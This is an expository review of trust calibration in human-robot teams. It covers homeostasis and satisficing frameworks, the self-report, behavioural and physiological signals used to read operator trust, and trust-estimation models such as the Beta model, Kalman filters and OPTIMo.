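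The operator may know that a road ahead has flooded, or that the mission has changed in a way the robot cannot detect. She may also be the best judge of whether the robot's behaviour fits her intentions. Her view should therefore count as evidence about the robot, but it is a poor starting point for a standard for judging her trust.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes a robot that uses its own successes and failures, and the feedback it has given a person, to work out whether that person should trust it. This allows for what the paper calls trust respect, in which the robot does not try to change distrust that seems to come from anger, distraction or frustration. Under the averaging rule above, an operator's bad mood could instead lower the trust that the robot appears to deserve. However, the robot still keeps the record it uses to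 assess its own performance.

The Canadian Department of National Defence's *Cognition and trust*, a call for research proposals that closed in June 2026, asks for more separation, with trust management frameworks "fully independent of the underlying autonomous systems". The stated reason is national control over technology and supply chains, but independence would also prevent a supplier's robot from evaluating its own performance.

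A robot's self-assessment is still useful, because its software may detect a lost signal long before anyone outside notices a delay. It would be better to treat self-assessment as one source of evidence and check it against others, such as arrival times or position reports from another vehicle. The estimate of deserved trust, as Hou describes it, could work well for faults that the robot can detect, but it is not independent enough to use for judging an operator when the robot and the operator make the same mistake.

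### Trust that is sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt's trust satisficing adds the amount of trust a task requires, which Hou's comparator lacks. Their framework also extends beyond the mission.

Along with the trust survey and briefing before a mission, the team agrees on a concept of operations. This plan specifies what the robot may do alone, what should trigger a change in its autonomy and who is responsible for its actions. For example, it might require closer human control whenever an unreliable drone flies near civilians.

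During the mission, the system repeatedly estimates trust and compares it with the level the next task requires. Webb and Hunt exclude pop-up questionnaires at this stage because people doing dangerous work would not welcome them. If trust is too low, or seems likely to become too low, a robot, a human teammate or a remote command centre can start a response. The response may change the operator's trust or give her more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot.

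After the mission, the team compares the system's estimates with logged data and, if there is time, with surveys and interviews. The team can then change how much weight the system gives to each signal of trust, and simulate whether a different response would have worked better. Hou's summary describes no such review, although one could reveal that the robot and the operator had shared a mistaken view.

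These phases take time that some teams do not have. Firefighters who meet an unfamiliar robot at an emergency cannot complete a survey and rehearse a detailed plan first. Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services could adopt standard plans in advance.

The late robot shows how a system's goal affects what it does. The robot's GPS signal is still missing, so it deserves trust of 0.60. Suppose carrying spare batteries requires trust of 0.50 and delivering medicine by a deadline requires 0.80. The table gives the system's response under three goals, which are homeostasis, a strict form of satisficing that checks only whether trust is sufficient, and maximising trust.

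| Operator's trust and task | Homeostasis | Strict satisficing | Maximising trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, batteries | Raise trust to about 0.60 | Raise trust to at least 0.50 | Raise trust as far as possible |
| 0.40, medicine | Raise trust to about 0.60 | Raise trust to 0.80, or give the operator more control | Raise trust as far as possible |
| 0.80, batteries | Lower trust to about 0.60 | Do nothing | Raise trust further |
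| 0.80, medicine | Lower trust to about 0.60 | Do nothing | Raise trust further |

Maximising trust is the worst policy because it could lead an operator who rightly doubts the robot to send it out alone with the medicine, which might then arrive too late.

Homeostasis gives the operator an accurate view of the robot in every row. With the medicine, that view would lead her to conclude that the robot should not go alone. But the comparator would then detect no gap, so it would not prompt the system to offer her manual control. In practice the two approaches overlap, since manual control is one of the responses in Hou's example.

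Strict satisficing handles the batteries efficiently because it leaves a harmless error uncorrected. It fails in the last row, where the operator's trust is high enough for the medicine, so the system does nothing even though the robot doesn't warrant that trust. It could also fail in the second row by raising trust to 0.80 instead of giving the operator more control.

Webb and Hunt avoid the strict version by including trust dampening for cases where the robot's abilities are becoming a poor match for the task. Their system must therefore estimate how much trust the robot deserves, as Hou's does, and also how much trust each task requires. They give no method for quantifying the trust a task requires. Their framework is an outline that they have not yet tested as a whole.

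### Designing for a particular team

McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, recommend first describing the team and its work in detail, including its goals, risks and desired results. Researchers could then run experiments to measure how much trust the team needs to achieve those results.

CHAI-T is a framework for people who design and study teams. It does not specify a component that would run during a mission. The framework's inputs are characteristics of the person, the technology and the setting. These affect trust and team processes, such as coordinating work or watching for a teammate's errors. Trust and these processes in turn affect outputs such as reliance and performance, which become inputs to the next round of work.

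McGrath and colleagues call each round a performance episode. In their example, an AI monitors data for anomalies, a task that arises with large radio telescopes. The AI finds a reading it cannot identify and alerts a human colleague, who acts on the alert or gives the AI feedback. The episode then ends, and what happened during it affects how much the person trusts the next alert.

The framework can help narrow down what a trust management system should monitor and change. Researchers have identified more than 470 factors that may influence trust in AI, far too many for one model. McGrath and colleagues therefore advise researchers to select the factors that fit a particular team and test whether they matter there.

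They also expect the effect of a factor to change over time. An AI's ability to explain itself may be critical in a new team but matter less once its members have worked together for a while. If so, an adaptation engine with a fixed ranking of responses would become less effective. For example, an operator who has already seen the robot lose its GPS signal 20 times may need only a new arrival time.

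The framework's team processes come from research on human teams. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these processes may not carry over to teams that include AI and call for experiments to find out.

### How far the design has been built

Hou writes in a summary that a large military exercise validated the IMPACTS concept and its seven trust dimensions. But in the 2021 paper about that exercise, Hou and colleagues write that it "only indirectly assessed" the validity of the model, which still needed direct testing.

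The exercise did not include a trust management system. Hou and colleagues had used the IMPACTS requirements to design a decision aid called Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. It guides the crew of an unmanned aircraft through the ten steps for releasing a weapon. The crew can see which steps are complete, and must get permission from a higher authority at two points. The aid also checks a planned strike against the rules of engagement and assesses the likely harm to civilians. It can refuse a launch that fails these checks and suggest an alternative.

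In November 2018 the aid formed part of a larger system for controlling several unmanned vehicles at Autonomous Warrior, a three-week exercise in Australia. Seven military experts watched an experienced operator use the system in live trials and took turns operating it in simulated trials that ran in parallel. They rated the whole system on seven qualities, including reliability, predictability and safety. These differed from the seven IMPACTS requirements, although security appeared on both lists.

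Four of the seven experts named the decision aid among the system's top three strengths, and one praised it because "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission". But the exercise combined prototypes from four countries, and the evaluators could not score each prototype separately on every measure. Hou and colleagues also report no comparison with an aid designed without the IMPACTS requirements.

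The results are therefore modest evidence that the requirements can guide the design of a useful tool, but they do not test the homeostasis loop, because the aid did not compare the operator's trust with the trust it deserved or respond to a gap between them. Hou leaves the prototype of the trust management system to future work, along with simulations and field trials to evaluate it.

In 2026 Canada's Department of National Defence was still seeking such a system. Its Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) programme called for research towards "a real-time system that measures, maintains, repairs, and calibrates trust" in situations ranging from reconnaissance to helping civilian authorities. The department expected to spend about 4 million Canadian dollars in total, with up to 1 million for each team until 31 March 2028.

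A Canadian university must lead each team, which must include researchers from at least three organisations. The department suggests combining psychology experts with machine learning engineers. It accepts projects at any stage from basic research to prototypes. Each project must include some testing, but a software simulation is enough. The department's proposed research topics include how to define and quantify trust.

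## Signals from which an operator's trust can be read

A trust management system must first estimate the operator's trust, but trust is an attitude and no instrument records it directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures that researchers have used instead. These fall into three families: self-reports, behaviour and physiological responses.

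The three families of measures capture different steps from belief to behaviour. According to Kohn and colleagues, questionnaires capture a person's judgement of how trustworthy the machine is, their attitude of trust or a mixture of the two, while behavioural measures capture only the action that follows. A measure can therefore give consistent results without measuring trust. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review that compares all three families, treats this question of validity as the main test of any measure.

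### Asking the operator

Questionnaires range from a single question to the 40 items of Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which ask people to estimate how much of the time a robot will behave in a given way. The most widely used published questionnaire has 12 items about topics such as reliability and deception. Researchers usually give a questionnaire of this length only after a block of trials or at the end of a task, but they can repeat a single question dozens of times in a block.

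A lighter method is to ask operators only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer. This gives the direction of a change but not its size. An operator whose trust falls from 0.9 to 0.8 gives the same answer as one whose trust falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

Self-report measures ask about trust directly, but the answers can be wrong. According to Kohn and colleagues, the 12-item questionnaire tends to produce favourable scores and is less sensitive than other measures. It also puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale, although some evidence suggests that a person can trust and distrust the same system at once. Webb and Hunt add that people understand the words in such questions differently. Operators questioned after a task must rely on memory, but questioning them during it interrupts their work.

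Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires they have written for their own studies, which makes it hard to compare their results.

### Watching what the operator does

Software can record an operator's behaviour without disturbing her. Each decision provides a new reading, so an operator who approves a result every minute provides 60 readings an hour, while one who watches an autopilot fly without incident provides almost none. The table lists several behaviours with the usual interpretation and another possible cause of each.

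| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a recommendation | More trust | No time to judge it |
| Leaving the automation to run | More trust | Too busy to take over |
| Taking over control | Less trust | Confidence in her own skill |
| Checking the AI's result | Less trust | Boredom in a quiet period |
| Deciding quickly whether to accept | More trust | Time pressure |
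| Responding slowly to an alarm | More trust | Distraction by another task |

Response speed is especially easy to misread. A quick decision to accept suggests trust, but so does a slow response to an alarm, because an operator who relies heavily on automation is less prepared to step in. Averaging all reaction times would therefore mix opposite signals. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether trust affects responses to alarms at all.

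Checking has better support as a signal of trust. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment with four drones in which researchers recorded how often participants opened an image to check it and how long they looked. Participants who received information about each drone's performance checked the faulty drone most, in line with their low trust in it. Among those who received none, neither checking rates nor trust ratings differed significantly between drones. The two measures therefore agreed whether or not participants could tell the drones apart.

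Kohn and colleagues consider delegation a strong sign of trust, because the operator hands over a task she could have done herself. But an experiment with two robots showed that people may choose a particular machine for reasons that have little to do with trust.

### Moving in step with a robot

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment behind Webb and Hunt's proposal to use synchrony as an early warning. The 22 participants inspected imaginary gas pipes by scanning codes around a room, and called a red or blue robot when a damaged pipe needed a joint inspection. Two experimenters drove the robots remotely. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes.

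In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants completed a 14-item trust survey before and after the task. The researchers added two questions, on whether the robots acted as part of the team and whether they had integrity. Ultrasound beacons on a hard hat tracked each participant's movement without requiring any response.

Webb and colleagues compared a robot's speed with the participant's whenever the robot was within two metres. They used cross-approximate entropy, a statistic that is lower when two series follow more similar patterns. They then compared how much this statistic changed from the first three minutes to the period after the interruption with how much each participant's trust changed.

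The table gives the correlations for the 20 participants, ten in each group, whose movement data was available. A negative correlation means people who lost more synchrony also tended to lose more trust.

| Group | Blue robot | Red robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robots stopped responding | −0.65 (p = 0.04) | −0.42 (p = 0.23) |
| Robots responded throughout | 0.34 (p = 0.34) | 0.18 (p = 0.61) |

Only one of the four correlations was statistically significant. If the tests were independent and no real relationship existed, at least one would be significant by chance about 19 percent of the time. The significant correlation did involve the robot that participants used most, where Webb and colleagues thought a stronger effect was likely. But they also point out that people may have found it hard to regain a rhythm after three minutes apart, or may have lost trust in the communication link rather than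 in the robots.

In the same experiment, a simpler measure, the number of messages participants sent, would have been a misleading sign of trust. Participants whose robots stopped responding finished with average trust of 60.5 percent, against 81.1 percent in the other group. Yet they sent more messages, about 18 to the blue robot and 17 to the red one, compared with 7 and 5 in the other group. This was probably because the robots weren't answering and the sessions lasted longer.

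Participants also completed more joint inspections with the blue robot, but 14 of the 22 said they mainly chose whichever robot was nearer, and the blue one happened to travel the same way round the room as most of them. Some said they trusted it more because it stayed close, so distance affected both their choice and their trust.

### Gaze, skin and brain

Physiological sensors can take many readings a second without asking the operator anything. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, measured electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) 256 times a second and the skin's electrical conductance 52 times a second. The equipment was intrusive, and a firefighter could not work under the conditions of the study. The researchers cleaned participants' skin with alcohol, applied conductive cream to the scalp electrodes and asked participants to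 keep their hands steady on a desk.

Participants imagined driving a car whose sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road. They chose "trust" or "distrust" after each report and then learned whether they were right. In reliable trials the sensor was always correct, and in faulty ones it was correct half the time. Akash and colleagues divided the recordings from 45 people into overlapping one-second windows and trained a program to classify each window as trust or distrust. The program was right 71 percent of the time when it used the same 12 signal features for everyone, and 79 percent when it used features selected for each person. With individually selected features, accuracy ranged from 62 to 100 percent across people.

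These figures overstate how well the program could detect trust itself. Akash and colleagues labelled every window from a reliable trial as trust and every window from a faulty one as distrust. In an earlier online test, several hundred other people had, on average, trusted the sensor in reliable trials and distrusted it in faulty ones. But the program may have learned to recognise surprise or mental effort, which faulty trials could also cause.

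The order of the trials is another problem. In the data the researchers analysed, each participant completed a block of one kind and then a block of the other, and the program trained a separate classifier for each person. A classifier could therefore use anything that changed with time, such as tiredness, to separate the blocks. Half the participants saw the blocks in reverse order, but that does not remove the problem within one person's data.

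The program also classified about a third of trust windows as distrust when it used the common features, and about a quarter when it used individual ones. Akash and colleagues argue that this would do little harm, because the system would aim to enhance trust. But the same error could cause a system that aims for calibration to miss over-trust, or to try to repair trust that was already too high.

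De Visser and colleagues report that two brain responses differed depending on whether people watched a reliable or an unreliable algorithm at work. Researchers usually have to average many such responses, each tied to a known event, to see them clearly, so Akash and colleagues consider the method impractical for continuous use.

Other bodily signals are just as ambiguous. Skin conductance also responds to stress, anxiety and mental effort. Webb and Hunt cite evidence that people who trust an agent more show a smaller rise in heart rate during an accident, but they also suggest using heart rate to detect danger in the surroundings. If a firefighter's heart speeds up beside a robot, she may be losing trust in it or the fire may be getting closer. Webb and Hunt also note that people may look at something for longer because they feel secure or because they feel uncertain. There are also privacy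 and legal limits on such sensing.

### Speech and the Army's trust toolkit

A crew's conversation over an intercom provides a signal of trust without any extra work from the crew. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes US Army software that combines such signals with surveys. Its first version included ten questionnaires, along with tools for analysing who speaks to whom, how often and about what. The developers planned to add physiological and other behavioural measures later.

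The toolkit colours trust scores from green for high to red for low. A soldier with a green score may have well-founded trust in a vehicle or may dangerously over-trust it, so the viewer also needs to know how reliable the vehicle is. The communication tools require more interpretation. One identifies people through whom many messages pass, on the reasoning that a team needs to trust them, but messages may pass through a commander simply because of rank. The toolkit's developers say that automatic transcription has been too inaccurate to make spoken content easy to analyse.

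Some of the same researchers had already tried a similar mix of methods on soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, report that four crews took part in live firing with robotic vehicles. Three scored at least 600 points out of 700. Yet the operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at only 1.57 out of 7, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. The soldiers had doubts about safety and reliability, and did many tasks manually.

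A system that measured trust by team performance would have misjudged these crews' trust. Kohn and colleagues accept performance as a measure of trust only when the automation is consistently reliable and researchers control everything else.

Brewer and colleagues also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6 to 8 percent of the crews' language, but only about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words may indicate how well a team is functioning and might improve measures of trust. But gunners have to find targets, so crews that talk more about what they see may simply be doing the job better, and four runs are too few to rule that out.

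In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, Li (2023) trained models to predict people's trust from the words they spoke to an AI and the sound of their voices. The study measured trust at 12 points. This method could be unobtrusive wherever people already talk to a system, but a voice can also change because the speaker is tired or annoyed about something else.

Large language models might extract more from the words. The pilot study *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) gave a language model five successive conversations between a professor and a student, and after each asked it about the pair's goals, abilities, reliability and willingness to collaborate. This tested its reading of trust between two people, not a user's trust in an AI. A chatbot judging its own user's trust would also have to interpret remarks about its work. For example, a programmer who writes "do it again"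 may distrust the result or have changed her mind about what she wants.

### Ten acceptances in a row

Suppose an AI classifies road images as sound or damaged, and an operator accepts ten results in a row without opening any of the images. She may trust the AI, or she may be too busy to check, have even less confidence in her own judgement than in the AI's, or not care whether the results are right.

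Suppose that under each of the four explanations she would accept any given result with a probability of 0.95. The probability that she accepts ten in a row is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, whichever explanation is true. Her acceptances therefore give no reason to prefer one explanation to another, and a hundred more would not help. But they are evidence against the possibility that she distrusts the AI and is able and willing to act on that distrust. If such an operator accepted half the results, she would accept ten in a row about once in a thousand times.

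To separate the four explanations, the system needs an observation for which they predict different results.

| Explanation | If her workload falls | If she rates the AI's ability and her own | If mistakes start to cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Keeps accepting | Rates the AI highly | Mostly keeps accepting |
| High workload | Starts checking | Rates herself above the AI | Checks only if she finds time |
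| Low self-confidence | Keeps accepting | Rates the AI low and herself lower | Keeps accepting or asks for help |
| Indifference | Keeps accepting | Could give any ratings | Starts checking |

Lightening the workload identifies operators who rely on the AI because they are busy, and raising the stakes identifies those who rely on it because they are indifferent. Operators' ratings of their trust in the AI and their confidence in themselves then separate those who trust the AI from those who lack self-confidence. Kohn and colleagues describe a scale that includes both ratings, based on the idea that people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence.

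None of these observations is conclusive. People tend to become more self-reliant when risks are high, so higher stakes may make even a trusting operator check more. An operator with too little to do may check more to keep busy. More than one explanation may be true at once.

During a mission, a system cannot ethically make the consequences of mistakes worse just to see how the operator reacts, but it can compare her behaviour in busy and quiet periods that occur anyway. This comparison is worth making before the system responds, because if it mistakes high workload for over-trust and displays a warning, it gives a busy operator one more thing to read. Combining several signals into a running estimate would not prevent this error if high workload affected them all in the same way.

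### Surveys in experiments and on missions

Asking the operator is the most direct way to obtain the ratings in the table. Pop-up surveys can do this well in an experiment, where the researcher can pause a simulation, ask every participant the same question at the same moment and accept some loss of performance. Webb and Hunt see the answers as useful for calibrating less obtrusive measures, since researchers need some record of trust to compare with a change in checking or movement.

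A mission rarely offers a safe pause in which to ask an operator how much she trusts a robot. Her trust is most likely to change just after the robot has failed, when she also has the least attention to spare. If she ignores the question, the system has no answer when it most needs one. Being asked may also change her answer, because a sudden request to rate her trust may make her suspect that something is wrong with the robot.

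Webb and colleagues asked about trust only before and after the task, so they cannot tell whether synchrony fell before trust did, which it must do to give early warning. They plan to study repeated reports of trust, which could establish the order.

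## Models that update the estimate of trust

No single signal reliably shows an operator's trust, but a trust management system receives many signals and has a record of what the AI has just done. The system keeps a running estimate of the operator's trust, H, and needs a rule for how far each new piece of evidence should move it. If H moves too far, one distracted minute will look like a collapse of trust, but if it moves too little, the system will respond late to a real collapse.

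### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a rule that needs only the AI's record and an occasional rating from the operator. It keeps two running totals, a for evidence that favours trust and b for evidence against it:

H = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a weight to a, and each failure adds a weight to b, which may be larger. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how likely each level of trust is, and H is its mean. The curve gets narrower as the totals grow, so it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. (Subjective logic, a related method, expresses this uncertainty as a separate number.)

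In this invented example, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3.

| Event | a | b | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| One success | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Eleven more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

It takes twelve successes to undo one failure, and the extra weight given to failures explains only part of this. With a weight of 1, the failure would have lowered H to 0.73, and recovery would still have taken four successes, because trust of 0.80 can fall much further than it can rise. A sharp drop after a failure therefore does not by itself show that an operator gives failures extra weight.

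The size of the totals also matters. If a is 80 and b is 20, H is again 0.80, but a failure of weight 3 lowers it only to 0.78. H would reach 0.50 only after 20 failures in a row, compared with two in the first case. Guo and Yang consider this slower change realistic, because an early failure may damage trust badly while a later one hardly affects it. The slower change becomes a problem if an update makes a familiar AI much worse and the operator reacts at once, because H would then fall far more slowly than her trust.

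### Regularities and types of user

The Beta model reproduces three regularities that Guo and Yang take from earlier experiments:

1. Trust at any moment depends strongly on trust just before it.
2. Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
3. Trust settles as a person keeps working with the same machine.

The model was tested on data from 39 people, who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones and rated their trust after every trial. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and also checked the drones' images for threats. They could see only one task's display at a time, so they had a reason to rely on the drones' threat alerts, which were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable.

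The data broadly fitted the regularities. Most people's ratings varied at first and then settled, and the best-fitting weight was generally larger for failures than for successes. The starting value of a also tended to be higher than that of b, which suggests that participants initially viewed the drones favourably.

The extra effect of negative events on trust may depend on the setting. In the simulated teams of *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), it varied with how often events occurred and whether the robot had a way to repair trust.

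The third is easy to mistake for calibration. If the AI succeeds with a constant probability r, the model's estimate settles at:

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

The table applies this formula to the invented weights of 1 and 3. As before, it treats trust and reliability as if they shared a scale.

| AI's reliability | Level at which trust settles | Shortfall |
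|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

An operator who followed this rule would under-trust the AI no matter how long she worked with it. Her trust would come to match the AI's actual reliability only if the weights were equal.

Guo and Yang also sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the three regularities, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four people almost always gave very low ratings. The types may reflect lasting differences between people, such as a general tendency to trust machines, but this experiment cannot establish that. One of the two features used to sort participants was how badly the model predicted their ratings, so "oscillator" partly means someone the model did not fit.

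### Fitting the model to a new operator

Fitting the model to a person means estimating four numbers: the starting values of a and b and the two weights. To simulate a new operator, Guo and Yang left out one participant at a time and used the other 38 to find which values were common. They then adjusted these values using the left-out participant's ratings from ten training trials and from every tenth trial after that.

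The average root-mean-square prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure of the typical error gives large errors extra weight. Errors varied a good deal between people, with a standard deviation of 0.053.

More frequent ratings improved the predictions:

| Trials between ratings | Average error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 0.085 |

Increasing training from 5 trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. If a designer can ask an operator only a limited number of questions, these results support spreading some of them throughout the work.

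The Beta model did better than two earlier models. Lee and Moray's 1992 model, which calculates trust from its previous level, task performance and recent faults, had an error of 0.101. OPTIMo, a more elaborate model described below, had an error of 0.139. However, Guo and Yang gave all three models only the machine's performance record and the ratings, so they had to remove the information about the operator's behaviour that OPTIMo normally uses. The comparison is a fair test of what each model can do with those data, but it doesn't show how well OPTIMo works with all the information it was designed to use.

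The two models used for comparison did not include the simplest possible rule, which is to assume that trust still equals the last rating. That rule might have done well, since most people's trust settled.

### Combining a prediction with a reading

Unlike the Beta model, state-space estimation uses the operator's behaviour between ratings. It treats trust as a hidden state described by two equations. One gives the expected change in trust after an event, and the other relates trust to behaviour that a sensor can record. For a driver in a partly automated car, the events could be correct alarms, false alarms and missed obstacles. The behaviour could include how long she looks away from the road and how much of the journey she leaves the automation on.

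Researchers first have to record the behaviour and trust ratings of a sample of drivers. They can then convert a new driver's behaviour into a reading of trust, with a variance that shows how unreliable such readings are. A Kalman filter, a standard method, combines each reading with the model's prediction and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance.

Suppose H was 0.85 before a false alarm, and the first equation predicts that the alarm will lower it to 0.80, with a variance of 0.01. The driver's behaviour then gives a reading of 0.50, with a variance of 0.04. The weight on the reading, known as the gain, is:

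0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

The new estimate moves one fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading:

H = 0.80 + 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.80) = 0.74

The variance of H falls to 0.008 because the estimate now combines the prediction and the reading. If the two had been equally reliable, H would have moved halfway to the reading, to 0.65.

Before the next reading, the filter adds some variance back because trust may have changed. If that brings the variance back to 0.01 each time, ten readings of 0.50 in a row will lower H to 0.53. This is useful if the driver has lost trust. But if she is watching the road because traffic is heavy, all ten readings will be wrong for the same reason. The ordinary filter treats errors in successive readings as independent, so it would lower the estimate and keep the variance low even if her trust were still 0.80.

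*Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* uses this kind of filter to estimate how much drivers trust a machine that shares control of the car. The filter's readings come from driving behaviour during different kinds of traffic event.

The simplest state-space models are linear. If their only input is a score for the AI's performance, a good score raises trust by as much as an equally bad one lowers it, which contradicts the second regularity. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) avoids this in a task where a robot clears objects from a table. It fits separate parameters for a success, a failure and an intervention by the person, and the robot can then plan its actions around the estimated trust.

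*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses a switched linear model, which applies one equation when performance is above a reference level and another when it is below. Near the ends of the scale, other equations keep the estimate between 0 and 100 percent. The model updates only when performance or trust has changed noticeably, which suits a supervisor and a robot that communicate intermittently.

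They fitted the model to data from 51 people supervising a simulated group of robots that searched a 50 km by 50 km area for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely to spread the robots. A wider formation searched faster but was worse at confirming survivors.

Williams and colleagues compared trust models with separate parameters for each person, shared parameters for clusters of similar people, and one set of parameters for everyone. They grouped people by how strongly their earlier trust carried over after good and bad performance. They conclude that the cluster version may be suitable for monitoring trust while asking the supervisor few questions. A new operator would need to supply only enough evidence to identify her cluster.

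### OPTIMo

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, combines more kinds of evidence. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced it in 2015. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, gives a full account. The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of quantities linked by probabilities and repeated at every time step. Trust is the hidden quantity. OPTIMo divides the work into short windows, often of three seconds, and does the following in each:

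1. It starts with a probability for every possible level of trust, dividing the scale into about 300 narrow bands.
2. It shifts these probabilities according to how well the robot is performing and whether its performance has just changed.
3. It compares each level of trust with what the operator did, such as taking control or pressing a button to report that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. If she has just given a full rating, it uses that too.
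4. It raises the probability of the levels that fit this evidence and lowers the others.

OPTIMo keeps a probability for every level of trust, so it can represent two conflicting possibilities at once. If the robot keeps failing while the operator keeps pressing "trust gained", the operator may have low trust and be inattentive, or may really have high trust. A Kalman filter would reduce both possibilities to a single curve centred on one value.

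An operator may also take control for reasons unrelated to trust, for example to send the robot along a different road. OPTIMo has a separate input for such reasons, so it does not count these interventions as losses of trust. This works only for reasons the designers have anticipated and the software can detect.

Xu's data came from 21 people supervising a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. Trust ratings were strongly related to how much people intervened but only weakly to the drone's own record of its failures, so OPTIMo uses performance to predict trust and the operator's behaviour to correct the prediction. But when participants repeated the same scenes, they intervened about as often even though their trust ratings had changed, which is a good reason to include ratings too.

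Xu fitted OPTIMo's parameters separately for each participant using the first five sessions and tested it on the next five. For one participant whom Xu describes in detail, the typical error in predicting trust ratings was 0.09. OPTIMo predicted with 72 percent accuracy whether this person would intervene and with 70 percent accuracy which of the three buttons they would press. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.91, but it was based on only five ratings.

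With the fitted parameters, this participant's estimated trust rose by 0.0064 in each three-second window of good performance. It fell by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure and by 0.0089 in each window after that. Thirty seconds of good performance would therefore raise trust by about 0.06, and thirty seconds of failure would lower it by about 0.09.

The model also predicts that this person is almost certain to intervene when trust is steady at 0.80, but has only about a 9 percent chance of intervening when it is steady at 0.85. An intervention from this person is therefore strong evidence that trust has fallen or was already below about 0.85. A more tolerant person might not intervene until trust was much lower, which is a good reason to fit the model to individuals. But the change from 9 percent to near certainty is very steep for a model that predicted interventions correctly only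 72 percent of the time, so the exact turning point deserves little confidence.

OPTIMo is fast, and Xu found it worked well with windows of three to five seconds. However, some of its evidence is hard to collect. An icon on the screen and a vibrating controller prompted participants to press one of the trust buttons every 5 to 10 seconds. Several said they had pressed the wrong button in haste, and Xu added an error term to the model to allow for this.

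### Beta reputation at each step of a task

The Beta model of Guo and Yang updates only when a task ends, but a robot that swings a heavy tile too close to an obstacle may lose a co-worker's trust well before then. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) therefore update the two totals at every step of a task.

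The model needs a score for each step, which comes from a neural network rather than a hand-written rule. A person moved a robot arm through the task several times, and the network learned to score the robot's movements by how well they matched these demonstrations. A score above a learned threshold counts as a success and adds to *a*, and any other score adds to *b*. The model also discounts older evidence, which should help the estimate respond to new evidence when the totals are large.

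In the experiment, the arm carried a tile around an obstacle in 20 steps, and the participant rated his trust after each run. The table shows how many percentage points each model's final estimate was from his rating in five test runs. The binary model is the researchers' own version of Guo and Yang's.

| Run | Participant's rating | Error of binary model | Error of step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
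| 1 | Moderate distrust | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Moderate distrust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High distrust | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | High distrust | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | High distrust | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The step-by-step model was less accurate in the first two runs but much more accurate in the last three, so its average error was 4.6 points, compared with 12.3. This is promising, but the evidence is very limited because there was only one participant, a 25-year-old man with technical experience of working with robots, and his five ratings took only two values.

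The experiment also could not test the method's main advantage, tracking trust during a task. In the first run, the estimate fell from 16 percent to below 10 and then rose to 21. The participant gave a rating only at the end, so nobody knows whether his trust changed in the same way.

Dagdanov and colleagues report fitted weights of 4.54 for failures and 3.79 for successes, which they say agrees with earlier findings that failures matter more. But much of the asymmetry in the updates comes from their formula rather than from the participant. The formula multiplies the success weight by the score, which is at most 1, and the failure weight by an exponential of the score's size, which is at least 1. If a good step scores 0.5 and a bad one −0.5, the good step adds 1.9 to a and the bad one adds 7.5 to b.

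### Choosing between the models

| Model | Evidence it uses during work | Personalisation | When it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model (Guo and Yang) | Successes and failures, occasional ratings | Each person, starting from earlier users | After each task |
| Kalman filter | Events and behavioural readings | One person or a group | After each event or reading |
| Switched linear model (Williams and colleagues) | Performance | Person, cluster or everyone | When a signal changes enough |
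| OPTIMo (Xu) | Performance, interventions, button presses, occasional ratings | Each person | Every few seconds |
| Step-by-step Beta model (Dagdanov and colleagues) | A score for each movement | One person, from demonstrations and ratings | At each step of a task |

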